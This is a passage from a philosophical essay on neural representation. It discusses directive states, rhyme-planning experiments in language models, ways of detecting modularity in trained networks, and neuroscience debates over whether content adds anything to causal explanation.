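Zina Ward's *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge* (2026) gives a reason to think that separability isn't enough. A directive state shapes what a system does, whether or not it also carries information about the world. Ward argues that many such states are only triggers. For example, the firing of a motor neuron in the spinal cord makes a muscle more likely to contract, but this doesn't make the firing a command to contract.

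Ward contrasts this with a state of the premotor cortex that leads a monkey to grasp something. This state can produce different movements, depending on the shape of the object and the starting position of the hand, that all end in a grasp. Mentioning the grasp helps explain how the monkey gets the same result in varying conditions. On Ward's account, a directive state is a representation if and only if it makes a specific causal contribution to an outcome and could do so through different behaviours. "Specific" means roughly that small changes to the state produce small changes in the outcome. This requirement excludes brain states that keep a person balanced while throwing a ball, since these help with many actions and don't represent "throw the ball".

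Decouplability in Ward's sense is different from separability. Someone can replace the governor's arms without upsetting the valve, but a given arm angle always sets the valve to the same position. By Ward's standard, the angle is therefore a trigger. (This leaves open whether it represents the speed descriptively, since Ward takes no position on states that merely detect things.)

The crayfish's coordinating bursts, by contrast, seem to meet Ward's conditions. *Neural control of interappendage phase during locomotion* reports that they can either advance or delay the strokes of other limbs. The same kind of signal can therefore keep the limbs in their usual relation by speeding one up or slowing it down, and changing when a burst arrives changes the result. But Ward's conditions may be too easy to meet. Christiaan Huygens noticed in 1665 that two pendulum clocks hanging from the same beam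 fall into step. Their vibrations also speed up or slow down each clock as needed, yet few people would say that the vibrations represent the clocks' final rhythm.

### Planning a rhyme

Language models provide a less mechanical example. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) asked Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku to continue a rhyming couplet after the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers analysed its activations with a replacement network of 30 million features and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model wrote the second line. They had expected it to improvise and find a rhyme only at the end of the line.

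When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the line break, the model tended to end the next line with "habit" instead. The earlier words in that line changed too, because "like a" leads naturally to "rabbit" but not to "habit". When the researchers activated a "green" feature from a different poem at the line break, the model wrote a line that ended in "green". The same intervention at other positions had no effect.

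In a random sample of 25 poems, they activated "rabbit" or "green" in this way, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. But they found features for a planned word in only about half the poems they examined. Either their method missed some plans or the model doesn't always plan.

In *What's the plan?*, Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They distinguish forward planning, which generates a state that encodes the coming rhyme, from backward planning, which coordinates behaviour with that state by using it to choose the words before the rhyme.

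They used averages instead of a replacement network. They took 85 lines ending in one rhyme and 85 ending in another, averaged the activations near the end of the lines in each group, and subtracted one average from the other. They then multiplied the difference by 1.5 and added it to the activations at a single position in a new poem. For example, after a first line ending in "wing", Gemma2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When pushed towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light". In nearly all the models, adding the difference produced the new rhyme about as often as the model normally rhymed correctly.

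Maar and colleagues tested whether models chose the earlier words of a line to lead up to the rhyme. They removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asked the model to supply the missing word. If the model had written the rest of the line with a particular rhyme in view, it should often return to that rhyme even without seeing the first line. All the models did so more often than chance. The results were similar when models answered questions. Pushing a model towards an answer that begins with a vowel also affected whether it wrote "a" or "an" beforehand.

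These experiments come close to the substitution test. A vector taken from other poems replaces the state that the current first line would have generated, and the model still writes towards the rhyme. But the researchers replaced only the generator, and didn't replace the way the model uses the state to check whether it still planned the right rhyme at the line break. The two processes are also less physically separate than in the crayfish. The model generates the plan and uses it at different positions in the text, but a transformer applies the same weights at every position, so changing them could disrupt both.

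The planned-word state is a good candidate for a directive representation in Ward's sense. With "green" activated, the model ended one poem with a "meadow's verdant green" and another with shelves "vibrant and green", so it reached the same outcome through different words. One of the lines that Lindsey and colleagues print for "rabbit" ends with "a timid hare". The output alone doesn't show whether the model failed to carry out a plan to write "rabbit" or carried out a broader plan to end with an animal of that kind.

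### Using a map and making one

Knowing that a system can use a state someone else has supplied tells us little about whether it could have produced that state itself. Wu shows this with a map of six locations. Two systems have the same table of which locations are connected and the same search procedure for finding the shortest route between any two. Both can work out routes that the mapmaker never thought of, so neither is just looking up stored answers.

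Now both systems receive reports about a new environment with six locations, stating whether each of the 15 possible connections exists. One system enters this information in a new table, while the other keeps its old table and continues to answer questions about the old environment.

Before the reports arrived, no question about the old map could have revealed this difference, because the systems differ only in what they do with evidence about a new one. For each of the 15 pairs of locations, we could ask whether they are directly connected, whether there is any route between them, and which route is shortest, and both systems would give the same 45 answers. Wu adds that the two abilities need not belong to different modules, since a single device could have both.

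Mapmaking can also refer to different abilities. In another of Wu's examples, a system can adopt any of six rules for classifying objects if someone states the rule, but it can't work out the rule from labelled examples, even when only one of the six fits them. So it can acquire new representations, but only from a complete description.

For neural networks, we therefore have to distinguish generating a state on one occasion from acquiring the ability to generate such states. A trained language model produces a new rhyme plan at each line break, so it doesn't only use plans made by others. But the weights that turn a line of verse into a plan came from training, and the experiments on rhyme don't show whether the trained model could learn an unfamiliar rhyme scheme from examples. The experiments with added vectors show that a model can follow a rhyme it has been given. To find out whether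 it chooses good rhymes, we have to test it without the vector.

### Whether a two-stage causal model is enough

A critic could accept that generating and coordinating processes are separable and still deny that this has anything to do with content. Two equations describe the vehicle completely:

s = g × x

action = r × s

These equations predict every result in the table for the normal and reversed generators, and replacing s = g × x with s = 1 gives the results for the jammed one. They also predict the result of the substitution test, because we can change the equation for s without changing the equation for the action. A model of the crayfish would have one set of equations for the limb circuits and another for the connections between them, and cutting the tracts would remove some of those connections. A model of rhyme planning would have a variable at the line break that affects the later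 words. Cao quotes the neuroscientist Florian Engert, who similarly describes the whole problem of the brain as translating one set of nerve impulses into another.

If the critic is right, content adds no causal information here and mainly helps the investigator. An engineer who knows that +1 means "lamp on the right" can design a new sensor without studying the old one. Researchers who think of a state as a plan for a rhyme may check whether it affects the words before the rhyme, which they might not otherwise have thought to do. But the critic can state both points in terms of variables, as with the rules of Othello.

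However, the critic's model doesn't identify which part is at fault. Suppose two vehicles always turn away from the lamp, one because it has a reversed generator and the other because it has an inverting reader. From the equations, we can work out how they differ and that changing either part of either vehicle would make it turn the right way. We can't work out that one vehicle has a false state and the other misuses a true one. For that, we need to know what s is supposed to indicate, which we might learn from the vehicle's training. If there is a fact about what s is supposed to indicate, content explains where the mistake is as well as whether the vehicle fails. In the vehicle whose generator and reader were both altered after training, restoring only the generator makes s true again but causes the vehicle to fail. We can predict the failure from the equations, but not that s is now true.

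As with Shea's theory, the critic can add the vehicle's history to the causal model, but would still have to explain why the original wiring counts as correct and the altered wiring doesn't. Some cases allow a more convincing answer than others. Schneider notes that the quarter-cycle delay makes crayfish swimming efficient. If selection preserved the coordinating neurons for that reason, a mistimed burst is an error even when the receiving neuron responds to it normally. In the language model, suppose an added vector makes a line end in "green" when the poem needs a rhyme for "light". If the state is a plan to write "green", the model carried out the plan, and the mistake was choosing it. If the state instead describes which rhyme the poem needs, it is false. The experiments on rhyme are compatible with both interpretations.

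## What modularity analyses can and cannot show

The crayfish's limb circuits and its coordinating neurons are different cells, so experimenters could cut the coordinating tracts and see what the limb circuits did without them. A trained network has no such visible divisions apart from its layers. Anyone who wants to know whether it has parts that work separately has to find the parts first. Researchers call these parts "modules", but the word covers at least three properties:

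- Wiring: the units in a group have strong connections with each other and weak ones with the rest of the network.
- Function: one part does one job, such as addition, and other parts do other jobs.
- Causal independence: the parts are separable, so someone can change one without changing how the others work.

Woodward's *What Is a Mechanism?* (2002) makes causal independence part of the definition of a mechanism. *Separate Modifiability and the Search for Processing Modules* (2003), by the psychologist Saul Sternberg, uses it to test whether two mental or neural processes are modules. To show causal independence, an experimenter needs two manipulations, each of which changes a different process and leaves the other unchanged.

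### Why one kind of modularity doesn't guarantee another

Suppose a network compares two photographs by running each through its own bank of units, and both banks share one set of weights. The banks connect only at a final unit that compares their results, so the wiring divides them cleanly. They also have different jobs, because one processes the left photograph and the other the right. But any change to the weights changes both banks, so they aren't causally independent. A programmer could give each bank its own copy of the weights, but that would arguably be a different network. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright argues against Woodward that causality can exist without modularity, and the two banks look like an example.

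Suppose a network has random weights and every unit connects to every unit in the next layer. A programmer can change any weight without changing the others, so the individual weights are causally independent. Yet the wiring has no significant clusters, and no unit has a particular function. Causal independence is therefore an interesting discovery only when it holds between larger parts.

Clusters in a network's wiring don't necessarily have different functions. For example, two unconnected groups of units could each work out the whole answer, and the network could then average their results. *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that a network can have fairly high modularity in its wiring and almost none in its functions. The sub-networks reliably specialised only when the connections between them were very sparse.

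Finally, a network can perform different functions without having separate clusters of units. In the tiny network whose two hidden units held its two inputs rotated by 20 degrees, each input had its own direction, but both directions used both units.

### Clusters in the wiring

The physicist Mark Newman introduced the best-known measure of clusters in a network of any kind:

Q = (1/2m) Σ (A_ij − k_i k_j / 2m) δ(c_i, c_j)

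The sum runs over all ordered pairs of nodes i and j, and the symbols have the following meanings:

- m is the number of links in the network;
- A_ij is 1 if i and j have a link between them and 0 otherwise;
- k_i is the number of links that i has;
- δ(c_i, c_j) is 1 if i and j are in the same group and 0 otherwise.

The term k_i k_j / 2m is roughly the number of links we would expect between i and j if every node kept its number of links but the links joined nodes at random. Q is therefore the share of links that fall inside groups, minus the share we would expect by chance.

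A network of two triangles joined by one link has seven links, so m = 7 and 2m = 14. In each triangle, two nodes have two links and the third has three, which makes seven link ends. If each triangle is a group, the A terms for each group add up to 6, because we count each of its three links in both directions, and the chance terms add up to 7 × 7 / 14 = 3.5. So Q = (1/14) × 2 × (6 − 3.5) ≈ 0.36. If we swap a two-link node from one triangle with a two-link node from the other, only two links remain inside groups, and Q falls to about −0.21.

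Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, used a related measure, the normalised cut. They divided the strength of the connections leaving each group by the total strength of the connections attached to its units, and added the results. Lower scores mean clearer clusters. In the two triangles, one of each group's seven link ends belongs to a link that leaves the group, so the normalised cut is 1/7 + 1/7 ≈ 0.29.

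They treated each unit as a node and the absolute size of each weight as the strength of a link. They then used a program to look for the best division into 12 groups, and repeated the analysis after shuffling the weights within each layer 50 times. This control is important because a few large weights can produce clusters by chance.

Five simple networks learned to classify handwritten digits, with some units randomly disabled during training and 90% of the weights removed at the end. Their average score was 8.35, compared with 9.25 for the shuffled versions, and each network had clearer clusters than every one of its shuffles. But the effect is modest. Dividing the scores by 12 shows that about 70% of the connection strength of an average group still led outside it, compared with 77% after shuffling.

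The result also depends on the type of network and how it was trained. Six large image classifiers each had clearer clusters than at least 99 of their 100 shuffles, but after pruning, none of 40 small convolutional networks had clearer clusters than all of its shuffles. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) reports that of ten networks trained on small colour photographs, only one had clearer clusters than all its shuffles, and five had less clear clusters than all of theirs.

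Filan and colleagues also investigated why clusters form. In one experiment, networks had to give the last digit of the sum of two digits pictured side by side. Processing the two halves separately would help with this task, and the networks did form clearer clusters, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, than networks trained on pictures whose two digits were always the same. But when they mixed two kinds of picture in one dataset, the scores fell between those for each kind alone. This counts against the idea that different clusters handle different kinds of picture.

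Another experiment used 3,000 pictures of random pixels with random labels. All ten networks trained without dropout memorised the labels, and their clusters were about as clear, relative to shuffled versions of themselves, as those of networks trained on digits. Networks that couldn't learn their random labels didn't form such clear clusters. Clusters therefore seem to come from learning, even when the pictures contain no strokes or objects for them to represent.

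*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) reports that forcing a network to form clusters lowered its accuracy and produced no meaningful specialisation. Making groups of units compete for inputs worked better, and the groups' activations came to correlate with image classes.

### Weights that do one job

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from functions instead of wiring. They froze the weights of a trained network and gave each weight a switch. They trained the switches so that the network could still do one chosen job with as few weights as possible. The switches could only keep or remove a weight, since rescaling weights might have given the network abilities it didn't already have.

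In one experiment, a network learned to add and multiply numbers modulo 100 (keeping only the last two digits of the result), using the same input and output units for both operations. Csordás and colleagues call the sets of switches masks, and the masks for the two operations shared more weights near the input and output than in the middle layers. When a simple feedforward network kept only its weights for one operation, it tended to perform that operation even when the input specified the other, which is evidence of specialised function.

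The next experiment tested whether networks reuse a part when a task requires the same operation twice. A network had to work out a + b and c + d, again modulo 100, with separate input and output units for each sum. The researchers found the weights needed for a + b, removed them, and tested both sums.

| Network | a + b after removal | c + d after removal |
|---|---|---|
| Feedforward network | 20% | 94% |
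| Recurrent network (LSTM) | 2% | 100% |

Both networks had scored 100% on both sums before the removal, so each had learned addition twice, in largely separate sets of weights. Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is difficult because a network would have to route both pairs of numbers to the same part, and weights that route information tend to transform it as well.

We could explain both sums by saying that the network adds the numbers it represents. This is true of its outputs, but it might lead us to expect that damage affecting one sum would also affect the other. The decomposition corrects that expectation by showing that separate parts of the network compute the two sums. The description in terms of addition can still be correct, because two separate parts can do the same job.

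A mask can also suggest what a part represents. The researchers removed weights that an image classifier needed only for the class "airplane". The network then tended to label airplanes as birds or ships, which also often appear against blue backgrounds. Perhaps the remaining weights responded to the background. Showing the damaged network airplanes on a runway could test this.

A trained mask, like a trained edit, may make some weights perform a function that they don't perform in the whole network. Removing the selected weights and testing the network on both tasks, as in the addition experiment, partly checks for this.

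### Splitting weights into components

A single weight may serve several jobs, in which case no set of switches can separate them. Parameter decomposition deals with this by dividing the weights themselves into parts that add up to the original. Suppose two units feed into two others, with these weights:

```
2  1     1.5  1.5      0.5  -0.5
1  2  =  1.5  1.5  +  -0.5   0.5
```

The first component responds only to the sum of the two inputs, and the second only to their difference. If both inputs are 1, we can remove the second component without changing the output. If the inputs are 1 and −1, we can remove the first. Both components use all four connections, so we couldn't find them by analysing clusters in the wiring.

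*Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced a method of this kind, which looks for components that add up to the network, are as simple as possible, and are needed as rarely as possible. Each component was as large as the whole network, so computing them all took a lot of computation. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) replaced them with smaller components like those in the example, each of which reads one direction in activation space and writes to another.

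Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied a stricter version to a small four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. They required that the unneeded components could be removed in any combination. Otherwise, two components that add 3 and −3 to the same output would look unnecessary because removing both has no effect, even though removing either one does. During training, their program searched for the most damaging combinations of removals.

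The model ended up with about 10,000 active components and needed an average of 205 of them at each position in a text. Many mattered only for a recognisable kind of input. For example, one pair worked together to detect "it" with a linking verb such as "is". Components in the attention layers typically spanned several attention heads, so the division into heads that engineers had built in did not match how the model divided up its jobs.

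These components are good candidates for causally independent parts, but the independence is only approximate. Using just the components that the method judged necessary, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 8 to 12% of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues also measured how far removals could shift the model's predictions, on a scale where 0 means no change. After a search of 20 steps for harmful combinations, the shift was 0.83, but after 160 steps it was 25. (They argue that complete resistance to such searches might not be desirable.)

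Bushnaq and colleagues also assume part of what their method seems to show, namely that a typical network doesn't use all its mechanisms on every input, and they train the components to be rarely needed. The number 205 therefore means little without the tests of how well the network performs after components are removed.

### Double dissociation

Before anyone could switch off individual weights, psychologists looked for modules by studying people with brain damage. Two patients form a double dissociation if one does task 1 much better than task 2 and the other does the reverse. Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* describes a classic pair. KT could read all regular words and invented words but only 47% of irregular words, while WB could read 90% of real words but not even the simplest invented ones. Many psychologists inferred that the brain has one module for known words and another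 for spelling rules, and that each patient had damage to a different one.

In 1995 the psychologist David Plaut showed that this inference can fail. His network learned to pronounce 40 words by mapping letters to meanings and meanings to sounds. Each meaning was a pattern over 98 units, with more of them active for concrete words, such as names of objects, than for abstract words. "Clean-up" units received an approximate meaning and sent activity back to correct it.

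Plaut's network lost mainly abstract words when he removed connections from the letters to the next layer, and mainly concrete words when he removed connections to the clean-up units. Two patients show the same contrast. CAV read 55% of abstract words and 36% of concrete ones, while PW read 13% and 67%. The network used both paths for both kinds of word, but McClelland and Lupyan explain in *Double dissociations never license simple inferences about underlying brain organization* that concrete words have more features and so make better use of the clean-up loop, while abstract words depend more on the direct path.

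Bullinaria replies that the two paths contribute differently, so the disagreement is mostly about whether to call them modules. The term seems right if "module" means a part with its own function, such as correcting an approximate meaning. But a psychologist who saw only the two patterns of errors would have inferred one module for abstract words and another for concrete words, and the network had neither.

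McClelland and Lupyan add a case in which one of the deficits comes from the training examples rather than from damage to the network. They trained a network to form past tenses, and the normal version got every verb right. A version that started with 80% of its connections missing learned 75% of regular verbs and 22% of irregular ones. Another version had all its connections, but its training examples often lacked the regular ending, as if a child had failed to hear it. It learned 38% of regular verbs and 97% of irregular ones.

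Chance can also produce a double dissociation. *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* reports apparent cases in a network with a single route and a single mechanism, and attributes them to the two ends of an ordinary bell curve of performance. If researchers damage a network many times and report only the most striking results, they may find some cases where the damage mainly impairs one task and others where it mainly impairs the other.

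Sternberg recommends looking for a double dissociation between processes within one task instead of between two tasks. In one example, people saw a letter or a digit on the left or right of a screen. Its position indicated which hand to use, and its type indicated whether to respond at all. The experimenters timed both decisions from electrical activity over the brain. Using a less natural pairing of sides and hands delayed the choice of hand by 121 milliseconds but the decision whether to respond by only about 3. Making letters and digits harder to tell apart delayed the decision whether to respond by 43 milliseconds but the choice of hand by only 2.5. Each manipulation affected one process and had little or no effect on the other, which is direct evidence that the processes are causally independent. Sternberg warns that showing "little or no effect" requires precise measurements, since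 the true delay behind the 2.5-millisecond estimate could be as long as 15 milliseconds.

### Language units and Donkey Kong transistors

Researchers now apply the older reasoning to language models. In 2024, AlKhamissi and others used a test that neuroscientists use to locate language areas in the brain to find a model's most language-selective units, then set those units to zero. They argued that these units form a language network. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) objects that setting units to zero can push a model's activations far outside their normal range. If the test picked units with unusually extreme activations, setting them to zero would impair the model whether or not they were involved in language.

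The size of a lesion also affects what it can show. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) selected the units that responded most to grammatical agreement. Removing the top 0.5% of a model's units had an average effect of 5.3% on a grammar test, compared with 1.0% for random units. For the top 5%, the figures were 15.2% and 12.7%. The small lesion is fairly good evidence that the selected units matter for grammar, but most of the larger lesion's effect could have come from removing that many units anywhere in the model.

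*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) looked for a double dissociation between languages in 17 models. Removing units selected for Chinese harmed Chinese more than English in all 17, but removing units selected for English reliably harmed English more than Chinese in only five, so only those five showed the double dissociation. The results also depended on how a unit's importance was measured. *Computational Lesions in Multilingual Language Models Separate Shared and Language-specific Brain Alignment* (2026) found that damaging a shared core of about 1% of the parameters disrupted all the languages, while damaging language-specific parameters had more selective but graded effects. These models seem to have parts that matter more for one language, but not a separate module for each.

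Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, tried the method on a system that engineers already understand completely. They simulated the 3,510-transistor chip from an early games console, removed one transistor at a time, and checked whether each of three games would still start. Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of another 1,560 stopped all three games. Removing any one of the rest stopped one or two of the games.

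A researcher who didn't know how the chip worked might conclude that it had a "Donkey Kong transistor". The causal finding would be correct, since Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs the transistor, but the name would misdescribe what the transistor does. It performs some small operation, perhaps as part of a circuit that adds numbers, and a fourth game might depend on it too.

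The chip does have modules, including one for arithmetic and several that store numbers, but the lesions didn't reveal them. Lesions to Plaut's network, by contrast, suggested two modules that it didn't have. Jonas and Kording suggest that lesions would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation instead of running a whole game. This supports Sternberg's preference for studying processes rather than tasks. "Language" may be too broad a task to study with lesions in a language model, just as Donkey Kong was for the chip.

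### Distinct contents without distinct parts

Researchers looking for modules often assume that if a system represents two things, it represents them in two places. In *Contents, Vehicles, and Complex Data Analysis in Neuroscience*, the philosopher Daniel Burnston calls a strong form of this assumption "algorithmic homuncularism". On this view, distinct parts of the brain carry distinct contents, and the causal steps between those parts match the steps of an algorithm. Burnston attributes the view to Shea, among others, and argues that it is false of at least some of the brain.

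His main example is a 2013 experiment by Valerio Mante and others. Monkeys saw a field of moving coloured dots and had to look left or right. On each trial, a cue signalled whether to go by the direction of movement or by the more common colour. Most of the cells the researchers recorded in the prefrontal cortex responded to a mixture of movement, colour, cue and choice, so there was no separate group of cells for each.

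The researchers saw the pattern clearly only when they treated the activity of all the cells as a point moving through a space. They found directions in this space that corresponded to movement, colour, cue and choice. Both movement and colour shifted the point on every trial, but only the cued feature pushed it consistently towards one choice.

Shea interpreted the result as showing two vehicles, one for the cue and another that varies in two ways, with movement and with colour. Burnston asks why there aren't three, or one that varies in three ways. He sees no fact that would settle this, because every cell contributes to every direction. He also rejects a division into stages, since the state of the population reflects all the variables at once.

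Burnston still thinks that the vehicles are real. On his view, a system has distinct vehicles for several contents if changes in each have distinct effects on the system's activity, and these effects together enable it to perform its task. Distinct vehicles can then use exactly the same cells, just as the rotated variables in artificial networks can use the same units.

I think this is a good argument against requiring separate cells or units, but it doesn't remove the need for causal independence. Burnston's vehicles are distinct because movement and colour affect the population differently. Mante and others recorded activity in the monkeys but didn't change it along one direction while holding the other directions fixed. They did send brief pulses of movement and colour input into an artificial network trained on the same task, and the pulses' lasting effects depended on the cue. In a trained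 network, researchers can also change the activations along one direction directly. If the effects are as specific as Burnston's account implies, the directions are modules in Sternberg's sense even though the cells or units are not.

### What representation needs from modules

A successful decomposition identifies parts that researchers can change separately, and these are candidates for vehicles. It doesn't determine their contents, just as the weights of the pair-matching network don't determine whether it compares faces or sounds. It also doesn't supply a standard of error. Burnston agrees with Shea that we have to refer to the system's task to treat a state as a representation.

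A network without modules in its wiring can still have representations. Suppose the warehouse robot stored its own position and the charger's position in the same 100 units, along different directions. If its wheels slipped, the activations would be wrong only along the directions for the robot's position, and the robot would make the same pattern of errors as it did with separate units.

Now suppose the robot's network computes the distance and direction of the charger directly from its sensors, without first computing the robot's position and the charger's position. The resulting state can still be true or false, and it can still explain why the robot reaches or misses the charger. But if the state is wrong, nothing inside the network makes it a mistake about the robot's position rather than the charger's. We also can't predict that the robot will miss the packing table by the same distance.

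In the extreme case, no part of the network's activity has a separate effect under any useful description, so only the whole pattern could have content. We could say whether the pattern was right for a given case, but not which part of the situation it misrepresented. Unless similar patterns also led to similar behaviour, such a network would be hard to distinguish from a lookup table, and its representations would explain very little.

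## What the dispute about neural representation contributes

Neuroscientists explained behaviour by what parts of the brain represent long before anyone could do the same for an artificial network. Philosophers and neuroscientists still disagree about whether such explanations add anything to causal ones. Most of their arguments also apply to artificial networks, but brains and networks differ in ways that affect the answer. Researchers have far less access to a brain than to a network, but a brain has an evolutionary history and a body that moves in the world.

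### Place cells and the fusiform face area

In 1971, John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky reported that some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire more when the rat is in a particular location. Neuroscientists call them place cells. Other neurons respond to the direction of the rat's head and the distance it has travelled. On the standard explanation, the rat finds its way because its brain combines these signals into a representation of where it is. The fusiform face area is a region of the human brain that is more active when people look at faces than at other things, such as houses. Researchers also explain face recognition partly by saying this area represents faces.

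Both descriptions are controversial. Richmond explains in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?* that neuroscientists have debated whether place cells represent the rat's current location or the direction it intends to move, and whether the face area represents faces or some broader category.

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, sort the evidence for such claims by how a neural response, r, relates to the feature it supposedly represents, s, to other features, n, and to later processing:

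- **Sensitivity** is how much r reveals about s: I(s;r) / H(s).
- **Specificity** is how much of the variation in r depends on s: I(s;r) / H(r).
- **Invariance** is how far r is unaffected by n once s is fixed: 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s), where I(n;r|s) is the information that n and r share when s is already known.
- **Functionality** is whether later processes use the information about s in r. It has no formula, because use is a causal matter and statistics alone can't establish it.

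Sensitivity, specificity and invariance range from 0 to 1. Suppose that half of a set of pictures show faces and, independently, half are brightly lit. A brain area responds at one of four equally common levels. Levels A and B occur only for faces, and C and D only for other pictures. The response always reveals whether there is a face, so sensitivity is 1. But the response has two bits of entropy and only one of them concerns faces, so specificity is ½. Invariance to lighting is 0 if the lighting determines whether a face produces A or B and whether another picture produces C or D, and 1 if chance determines it. A decoder could identify the faces perfectly in either case.

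| Property | Usual test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | Infer the feature from the activity | Researchers can infer a rat's position from the activity of many hippocampal cells |
| Specificity | Predict the activity from the feature | The face area did not respond to houses |
| Invariance | Change other features and keep this one fixed | The face area responds to faces from the front and from the side |
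| Functionality | Change the activity directly | Stimulating place cells for a location where a rat had found a reward made it behave as if it were there |

Pohl and colleagues warn that these results must be interpreted carefully. For example, the claim that an area does not respond to houses is based on a failure to find an effect.

The results also depend on which other features the researchers consider. Suppose a response tracks only the colour of apples, and 90% of ripe apples are red and 90% of unripe ones are green. If ripe and unripe apples are equally common, the response has a sensitivity to ripeness of 0.53. If we look only at green apples, or only at red ones, the response carries no information about ripeness. A researcher who never thought of colour could easily conclude that the response represents ripeness.

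Functionality is the hardest property to establish by observation alone. Activity that spills over into a neighbouring area could carry information about ripeness and correlate with whether someone eats the apple, even if it plays no part in the decision. The best evidence comes from interventions. In a 1990 experiment, researchers stimulated monkey brain cells that respond most to one direction of movement, and the monkeys' reports shifted towards that direction.

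Researchers use the same properties to criticise claims about representation. Cells in the parietal cortex respond to how many things an animal sees, and inactivating them stopped monkeys from responding to number. But in some human studies, parietal activity also depended on the size of the items. The area may represent a mixture of number and size, or it may represent number by itself only when a task requires it.

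Pohl and colleagues don't present the four properties as a definition of representation, and none of the four involves truth or falsity. They discuss error when they consider how to read a neural code. If a line is at 30 degrees and a person reports 25, either the brain represented the line as at 25 degrees or something went wrong later. This is the distinction between a false state and the misuse of a true one. But we can't tell from the four properties which responses are false. If the face area responds to every face and to one house, it is more sensitive to "a face or that house" than to faces, so the disjunction problem remains.

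### Causal mediators and a higher standard

John Krakauer and William Ramsey think that Pohl and colleagues overstate what we gain by positing neural representations. As Sprevak and Fallon summarise their argument, we could explain and predict just as much by treating the neural states as causal mediators without content. *Mental Representation Without Neural Representation*, a preprint that replies to a 2024 version of Pohl and colleagues' paper, goes further and concludes that what researchers commonly present as evidence for neural representations is not evidence for them.

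In the experiment on monkeys, for example, movement on a screen affects certain cells, and those cells affect what the monkey reports. Anyone who knows this can predict that stimulating the cells will change the reports and that damaging the cells will impair them. Calling the cells a representation of movement doesn't change either prediction.

The other properties don't separate representations from mediators either. The pressure in a car's brake line is sensitive to how hard the driver presses the pedal, and largely specific to that. It is invariant to the colour of the driver's shoes, and it is functional because it slows the wheels. If these properties were enough, the pressure would represent how hard the driver presses. Pohl and colleagues mention a stricter measure that counts only information shared by the feature, the response and the behaviour, but the brake pressure would score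 highly on that too.

Krakauer and Ramsey therefore want a higher standard of evidence, based, for example, on how a state is "consumed" in higher-level computations. This develops Ramsey's earlier demand for an account of what a state does when it serves as a representation.

A 2015 experiment suggests what such evidence might look like. Researchers gave sleeping animals rewarding brain stimulation linked to the spontaneous firing of place cells. When the animals woke and returned to their enclosure, they headed for the location where those cells normally fire. We would not expect this if being in a location simply made the cells fire and the firing then caused movement, because the animals set off for a place where they weren't. Other parts of the brain seem to have used the cells' activity as a specification of where to go.

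A critic could build a more complicated causal model, with variables for goals and routes, that would predict the result without reference to content. Any attempt to make content explanatory by setting a higher standard faces this difficulty. Consumption is a causal process, so the standard picks out a more interesting class of mediators but doesn't show that their contents are additional causes. It could still help us decide which mediators should be called representations. Othello-GPT's board state, for instance, would meet the standard much better than the brake line, because later layers combine information about many tiles to work out the legal moves.

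A separate question is how high to set the standard for representation. In the abstract of a talk, Krakauer reserves representation for overt, deliberate thought, such as contemplating black holes or imagining Narnia, and holds that most intelligent behaviour does not involve it. An arctic fox, in his example, "does not worry about what ice is". The preprint likewise accepts representations at higher levels of analysis and objects only to treating neural states as representations. By this standard, editing Othello-GPT's board would not show that the network has representations, however well it predicts moves.

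### Inferring representations from behaviour

The exchange so far has been about recordings and interventions. Aizawa points out in *Evidence for Representation* that scientists also posit representations because they explain behaviour. In 1948, 23 years before O'Keefe and Dostrovsky recorded from place cells, the psychologist Edward Tolman inferred from how rats found their way through mazes that they had "cognitive maps".

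Aizawa calls this kind of reasoning abduction, which means inferring a hypothesis because it explains some evidence. The behaviourist B. F. Skinner objected that we give unobserved ideas exactly the properties needed to account for the behaviour, so the ideas don't really explain it. Aizawa replies that other sciences rely on abduction, and that Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley used it in their Nobel Prize-winning work on nerve cells. Skinner's objection is also weaker when researchers can check the hypothesis independently, as they could once they had recordings from place cells.

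However, Aizawa admits that nobody has a theory of how evidence from behaviour and from single cells should fit together. It isn't clear whether researchers observe that a cell represents a location or infer it from the cell's firing. Eric Thomson and Gualtiero Piccinini argued in 2018 that neuroscientists have observed neural representations, but *Representations are (still) theoretical posits* (Drayson, 2025) maintains that they haven't.

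Abduction gives us good reason to believe in internal states with a suitable structure, but it doesn't refute the causal-mediator account. If a rat takes a shortcut it has never used before, it probably isn't repeating a memorised series of turns. A map would explain the shortcut, but so would causal mediators related to one another as the places are. Aizawa deliberately separates abduction from theories of how to choose between rival explanations, so abduction by itself doesn't favour the map over the mediators, or the reverse.

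Researchers who study artificial networks can read the networks' internal states from the computer's memory, so they don't need to infer that those states exist. They still have to infer which states produce a given behaviour and what, if anything, the states represent.

### Models and distant causes

Some philosophers accept that representation is important to neuroscience but deny that this is because content is a cause. Richmond asks what the concept of representation lets scientists do, and answers that it lets them project the structure of one domain onto another. Philosophers usually assume instead that a representational explanation works by attributing a special property to part of the brain, and then ask what this property is.

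One of Richmond's examples is the Antikythera mechanism, an ancient Greek device for calculating the movements of the sun and moon. Researchers use their knowledge of an irregularity in the moon's motion to understand and describe the pin-and-slot device in its gears. He thinks this method doesn't depend on whether the mechanism "really" represents the moon.

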